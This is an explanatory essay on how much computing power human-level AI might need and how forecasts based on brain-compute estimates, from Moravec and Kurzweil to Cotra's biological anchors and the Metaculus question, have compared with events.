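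Test results can be misleading in both directions. Astra's failure to solve 66 of 68 famous open problems is not a good reason to deny that it is AGI, since nearly every mathematician would fail too. But solving the other two doesn't mean that it can run a small business for a year. Mistral Large 4's score of 41% on Terminal-Bench is better evidence that a system falls short of AGI, if competent programmers can do most of those tasks. Carlsmith's standard covers every cognitive task a brain can do, so a lasting inability to learn on the job would rule out current systems. Some of them may well qualify under a standard based on passing a fixed set of tests.

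Suppose the answer is yes. A petaflop of arithmetic is then almost certainly enough for one system at a conversational pace, even though the best models' sizes are unpublished. To need more than a petaflop at 3.6 tokens per second, a model would have to have

10^15 ÷ (2 × 3.6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 active parameters,

or about 2,700 times as many as Mistral Large 4. If it wrote 100 tokens of hidden reasoning for each token it spoke, the limit would be about 1.4 trillion active parameters, which is high but not out of the question for a closed model. The memory would still have to come from several GPUs.

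If the answer is no, a system could still use 2,700 times as much computing as Mistral Large 4, which uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s at speaking speed, before it needed more than a petaflop. Continual learning by the usual training method would probably multiply the computing by only two or three, though each copy would then need its own parameters in memory. Larger networks, longer reasoning and more agents could use up the rest of the petaflop, especially in combination. For example, a network with 30 times as many active parameters that writes 100 times as many tokens in the same time would need slightly more than a petaflop.

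This margin is informative only if AGI turns out to be an extension of current language models. If AGI requires a different kind of program, as Byrnes expects, that program could need much less or much more computing than a language model, and we can learn little about which from how much computing current systems use.

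## How forecasts built on compute estimates have fared

Since the 1980s, people have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In the simplest version, a forecaster estimates the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, works out when a computer that fast will be cheap, and expects human-level AI around then. Several of the predicted dates have passed and others are close, so we can compare the forecasts with what has happened.

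### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec estimated from his retina calculation that the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second. He wrote in the same 1998 paper that the fastest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of this, and that their successors ten years later would be more than fast enough. He didn't expect anyone to run an artificial mind on one, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars could do physical simulations that nothing else could, while human minds were already plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

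He was right about computer speed. Roadrunner reached a petaflop in 2008, ten years later. The RTX 4090 gaming card, which went on sale in 2022 for somewhat more than $1,000, does 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to his figure for the brain.

Moravec was wrong about memory. Computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each instruction they could perform per second, and he expected this to continue, so his brain-sized machine would have 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB, about 4,000 times less. If Cannell is right that a brain-sized network needs its full memory, the cheap machine Moravec forecast doesn't exist yet.

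Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10^16 calculations per second, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The 2025 forecast *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

The group considers the track record of such forecasts "surprisingly good" compared with what most people at the time would probably have said. This is a reasonable but provisional view of Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts. There is no agreement that AGI has arrived, so the group is mostly comparing old forecasts with newer ones, including its own.

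Moravec's forecasts are harder to grade because he gave several dates. The group says he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, while Holden Karnofsky gives his prediction as 2010 to 2020 and Cannell gives it as about 2028. These dates may refer to machines at different prices. The group also says that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. By 2009 he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he believed computer prices were falling more slowly. If AGI arrives in 2030, the 2028 date will have been two years early and the 2010 date 20 years early.

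### A brain for three dollars an hour

Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, tested Moravec's estimate against the price of computing. She converted his 10^14 instructions per second to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical relationship between the two measures in real computers. In 2015 it cost about 10^-13 dollars to use one FLOP/s of computing power for an hour, so a brain's worth cost

3 × 10^13 × $10^-13 = $3 per hour.

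Since about 2009, by this calculation, the hardware had cost less than a person who earns $100 an hour. Grace concluded that if Moravec's estimate, her conversion and her prices were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but her test can't show which. Matching the brain might take far more computing than Moravec thought, or the hardware might have been sufficient and nobody knew how to program it.

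Grace also doubted that anyone would wait for a $1,000 machine. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, and a human-level system could earn several hundred times as much. She expected somebody to build one by the time the hardware cost $1 million. That price makes Moravec's date more than a decade earlier, so the lack of AGI in 2015 was stronger evidence against his assumptions than it would have been at his price of $1,000.

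She did the same calculation for Kurzweil's figure and for the three levels of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's report on brain emulation. The last column of the table shows when each amount of computing would cost $100 an hour if prices fell tenfold every four years, as she assumed.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | about 2009 |
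| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The assumption about prices soon looked too optimistic. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) reports that prices had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with a long-run average of every four years. At the slower rate, the computing power in Kurzweil's estimate would fall to $100 an hour between 2025 and 2031, while the amount needed at the metabolome level would not cost that little until the next century.

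AI Impacts also estimated when a computer would match the brain's operations per second for no more than it costs to employ a person. If people cost about $100 an hour, a computer that runs for three years can cost $2.6 million. Let H be the FLOP/s per dollar that such a computer needs, C the FLOP/s per dollar of current hardware, and R the factor by which C grows each year. The number of years to wait is then

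T = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log R.

Assuming that the brain performs 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, T came out between −14 and 41 years, where a negative number means the date has already passed. After considering a wider range of estimates, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed in 2017, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. If hardware were the main obstacle, human-level AI should appear at about the same time as the hardware. Human-level AI had not appeared, so the 30% chance that the hardware already existed was some evidence that software matters a great deal. The evidence was weak because the hardware probably hadn't arrived.

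### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec, Kurzweil and Grace all asked when people could afford to run a human-level system. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the colleague who needed Carlsmith's figures, forecast when people could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra began with the computing power needed to run an AI system. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was about 10^15 FLOP/s, and Cotra used about 10^16 because AI software would probably be less efficient than a brain.

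Her next step was to estimate the training compute. A neural network learns from a large number of examples, so

training FLOP ≈ FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle factor is the "horizon", which is how long the system must work before it can find out whether it did well. A system learning to predict the next word finds out within a moment, while one learning to run a research project might have to work for months before it gets any feedback. Suppose a system uses 10^16 FLOP per second and needs 10^14 examples, a number chosen only for illustration. Training then takes 10^30 FLOP with a horizon of one second, 6 × 10^35 with a horizon of a week, and 3 × 10^37 with a horizon of a year.

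Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she gave some weight to several. She also included requirements estimated in other ways, such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 30 years of brain activity comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Another estimate was the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. These biological comparisons are the "anchors" in the model's name.

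Finally, she forecast how much training compute a developer could afford each year. This depends on how much developers are willing to spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how efficiently their algorithms use those FLOP. For each year, the model gives the probability that a developer could afford the required compute. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of her report, that probability was 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

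The compute needed to run an AGI has little effect on the forecast date of its arrival. If a system needed one petaflop instead of ten, and nothing else changed, training it would take a tenth as much computation. Cotra estimated that affordable compute was growing about 3.6-fold a year, so this would make the date less than two years earlier. The effect is perhaps twice as large if a smaller system also needs fewer training examples. Even a perfect forecast of the date would therefore be weak evidence about whether a petaflop is enough to run an AGI.

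### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that we can learn very little from the brain about how much computing engineers will need. The date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about intelligence, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. We can extrapolate the available computing from a graph, but we don't know the other two, and he thought that not knowing either one was enough to ruin the forecast.

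He recalled an earlier argument that building AGI might take as much computation as evolution had used, which had seemed absurd to him even then because nobody would build an AI by repeating evolution. Researchers later found that training neural networks directly took far less computation. He thought Cotra was making the same mistake with the methods of 2020, and that whatever method first produced AGI would use computing differently.

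Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict strong AI is about thirty years away. Cotra's median was also about thirty years away, and he suspected that her many uncertain inputs had left her enough freedom to reach a date that felt reasonable.

Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim she hadn't made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. He argues that once people can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive, brute-force method, they will probably build it, either that way or more cheaply. On this view, Cotra's dates are a soft upper limit, and a new method would only make AGI arrive sooner.

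He also didn't think Platt's law fitted the data well. His own median forecast for transformative AI was 40 years away, while some people who had studied the same report expected it within 15. He added that if AGI arrives around the middle of this century or earlier, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for several decades.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most about whether training a huge neural network could produce general intelligence at all. If it can't, an upper limit based on that method is worthless. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design would probably work, given enough computing and decades of further ideas.

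So far the evidence favors Karnofsky. The best models of 2026 descend from GPT-3 and are far more capable than GPT-4. But developers have also added new kinds of training and long chains of reasoning, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky doubted.

But on Karnofsky's reading, Cotra's forecast gives little guidance about when to expect AGI. If her date is only an upper limit, AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2050 would both be consistent with it. Cotra herself thought the reasons to expect an earlier date roughly balanced the reasons to expect a later one, and she treated 2052 as a central estimate. A central estimate is more useful than an upper limit, but it can be wrong in either direction.

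### The input that was too low

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander returned to the model and found that most of it had held up. AI had improved mainly because developers trained larger models with more computing power. Cotra's estimates of how quickly spending would grow and chips would get cheaper had also been close, although she left out the growing length of training runs. But most forecasters now expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

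The biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who had looked at the best image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much computation it took to train each one to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. Over seven years, that is

44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7 times per year.

Cotra then lowered the rate to about 1.3 times per year. She reasoned that researchers improve quickly on a narrow test they can measure, but nobody could measure progress toward a transformative system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in areas such as vision and language. Alexander compares her figure with Epoch's later estimate of 3 times per year. He explains that progress looks faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy task like matching AlexNet,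 where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

The difference between 1.3 and 3 looks modest for one year but becomes enormous over a decade.

| Gain per year | Gain after ten years | Years to gain a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 14 times | 53 |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 220 times | 26 |
| 3 times (Epoch) | 59,000 times | 13 |

A simplified version of the model shows the effect on the date. Alexander puts the most advanced training run of 2020 at about 10^23 FLOP and AGI about twelve powers of ten beyond that, so AGI would require about 10^35 FLOP. He gives the total annual growth in Cotra's forecast as 3.6-fold, so spending and hardware must have contributed a factor of about 2.8. Epoch later put the growth from spending, hardware and longer training runs at 3.6-fold a year.

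| Growth per year in computing | Growth per year from algorithms | Total growth per year | Year it reaches 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2042 |
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 2038 |
| 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 2033 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was ten years later than the first row because she also allowed for much larger requirements and expected spending growth to slow. Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years between the first and last rows. This agrees with a more careful calculation that Alexander cites. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. It gave 2043, or about 2030 with Epoch's growth rates.

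Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out in passing that this part of the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn had objected that using a single value for algorithmic progress, instead of a range, made Cotra's model too confident.

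A range would still be very wide today. The estimated gain of about 3 times per year has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 5, which compounds over ten years to between 1,000 and 10 million times. The corrected date of about 2030 is therefore also uncertain, and its agreement with current opinion doesn't show that it is right.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose objection Alexander repeats in *Open Thread 422*, found a different problem with one of Cotra's inputs, which put AI algorithms about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) behind the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a GPU with that of a brain. Most of these have nothing to do with the AI algorithms of 2020. Someone could have made the same comparisons in 2000 and got nearly the same answer, even though algorithms improving 1.7-fold a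 year would have become about 50,000 times better by 2020. If so, she forecast how fast algorithms would improve without a sound estimate of how good they were at the start.

### Did social pressure choose the date?

One reader of Alexander's review suggested, less charitably, that social pressure had perhaps largely settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The reader was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deliberate deception. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra later moved her median to 2040 as opinion around her moved in the same direction, and that she attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking with people rather than to new events.

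Alexander replied that looking into this had made him less inclined to believe it. Only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. He thought her date would have been much too late even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down.

The reader replied that Cotra's own update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So she must have had other ways to get an earlier date in 2020. The reader also admitted that the theory of social pressure is worryingly hard to disprove.

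In the simplified model, using the study's rate of 1.7 brings the date forward by four years, less than half of the correction needed, so rounding down explains only part of the error. But Alexander found that Cotra's smaller errors all made the date later. Social pressure or chance could explain that. Cotra also updated the forecast before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when public opinion about AI changed most. We can't tell from one forecast which explanation is right, but the dispute is a good reason to distrust a model with many adjustable inputs when its answer matches what people already found reasonable.

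### How much more training takes than running

Moravec expected robot software to be trained and run on different machines. He imagined factories with computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, which would train the software and copy it to every robot. How much more computing power training needs than running remains one of the largest disagreements in the subject.

Byrnes's and Karnofsky's ratios of training compute to the compute for a year of work differ by about seven powers of ten, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Byrnes's ratio, based on a human upbringing, is 20, and Karnofsky's is several hundred million. A system that runs on one petaflop uses about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Training it would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP with Byrnes's ratio, only a few times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and about 10^31 FLOP with a ratio of 300 million.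 If the compute developers can afford grows 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, they could afford the first training run in about 2021 and the second in about 2028.

For an existing language model, the ratio is somewhere between the two. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as running. At the speed of ordinary speech, 3.6 tokens per second, a model produces about 110 million tokens in a year. The ratio is therefore

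3 × 300 billion ÷ 110 million ≈ 8,000.

Larger networks usually need more training data, which raises the ratio, so extrapolating to much larger networks can produce Karnofsky's figure. If Byrnes is right, the human ratio is also possible, but only with a learning method as efficient as the brain's. Evolution might have done much of the learning in advance, so a child's twenty years might understate the training needed. Byrnes mostly rejects this objection because he thinks a small team of programmers could work out whatever evolution built in.

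Cannell's 2022 alternative to Cotra's model is close to Byrnes's view. He argued that the abilities of a brain or an AI system depend mainly on the total computation used in its learning, which he calculated as operations per second multiplied by training time.

| System | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
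| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

On this scale GPT-3 was only about a factor of 30 below a human. Cannell predicted that AI would match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. His dates are much earlier than Cotra's mainly because he based them on the computation in one human lifetime. Cotra included that measure but gave it less weight than the requirements based on neural networks.

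Cannell's model fits the general pattern well, but the comparisons are loose. He chose the systems himself, and it is hard to judge whether a program that transcribes speech is more intelligent than a lizard. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Cannell's figure for a human, but GPT-4 was not generally intelligent in the way people are. Cannell had allowed for this by saying that AGI might need new algorithms as well as more compute.

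His full table also includes the computers that once secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum by solving arbitrary puzzles. They learned nothing from performing 5 × 10^28 operations, which is thousands of times as many as a human brain performs in its years of learning.

### The Metaculus forecast

In a question that Metaculus opened in 2019, forecasters directly estimate how much computing power it will take to match human mental ability. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 300 petaflops. By November 2025, the median from 126 forecasters had fallen to 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 160 petaflops.

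The forecasters disagreed widely around the median. The middle half of the forecast runs from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a factor of about 150,000. The forecast assigns a 7% probability to a requirement below 10^12 FLOP/s and 4% to one above 10^26. One petaflop is a little above the lower end of the middle half, so the forecasters collectively gave it somewhat more than a one-in-four chance of being enough.

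It is also unclear what kind of system the forecasters had in mind. Anthony Aguirre (2019), who wrote the question, let it cover a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or a computer that reaches parity with human intelligence, if any of these exists by 2075. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell the machine from a person by conversation. An emulation might need 10^18 FLOP/s or far more, while a program that only has to pass a test might need much less. Someone who expects emulation first and someone who expects a language model first could give very different numbers even if they agree on how much compute each needs. As Byrnes noted, the question sets a much lower bar than he does, yet its median forecast is at least 1,000 times his estimate.

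Aguirre intended the question more as a way to collect estimates than as a prediction. It may not resolve until 2075, and resolving it then requires someone to publish an estimate accurate to within a factor of five. Forecasters get no feedback for decades, so the median is better evidence of what interested people believe than of how much computing AGI needs.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

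Forecasters who paid attention to computing power got some important things right. Moravec correctly expected AI to improve as researchers got faster hardware, and programs to learn more of their content from examples as computers grew more powerful. He also predicted the speed of cheap computers about 25 years in advance. Cotra foresaw the growth in AI spending when large language models were still a specialist interest. Anyone who relied on her model in 2020 would have been better prepared for the next six years than someone who thought AGI was too remote to consider.

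The most basic mistake was to assume that the software would exist once the hardware did. By Moravec's figure, a company could have rented as much computing power as a human brain for $3 an hour in 2015, but there was no humanlike software to run on it. The AI systems that later became useful needed new network designs, huge collections of text and expensive training, none of which is included in an estimate of the compute needed to run a system.

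Some forecasters also treated an amount of compute that might be sufficient for AGI as if it were necessary. Grace's later dates, 2027 to 2055, are based on the compute needed to emulate a human brain in detail. Someone could build an AGI long before emulation becomes affordable, and Grace recognized this by including Moravec's much smaller figure alongside those dates. People make the same mistake when they take Cotra's 2052 as the earliest plausible date, although her calculation covered only one route, which requires a lot of compute.

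Cotra's model was fairly accurate apart from its estimate of algorithmic progress, but that one error spoiled the forecast. Detailed work on the brain's FLOP/s couldn't make up for it, because an error in an annual growth rate compounds every year, while a tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the answer only once.

The Metaculus question doesn't define its target clearly. Forecasters can't converge on a number if some are estimating the compute needed to copy a brain and others the compute needed to pass a conversation test. More information about neurons or GPUs wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because they would first have to agree on which machine they meant.
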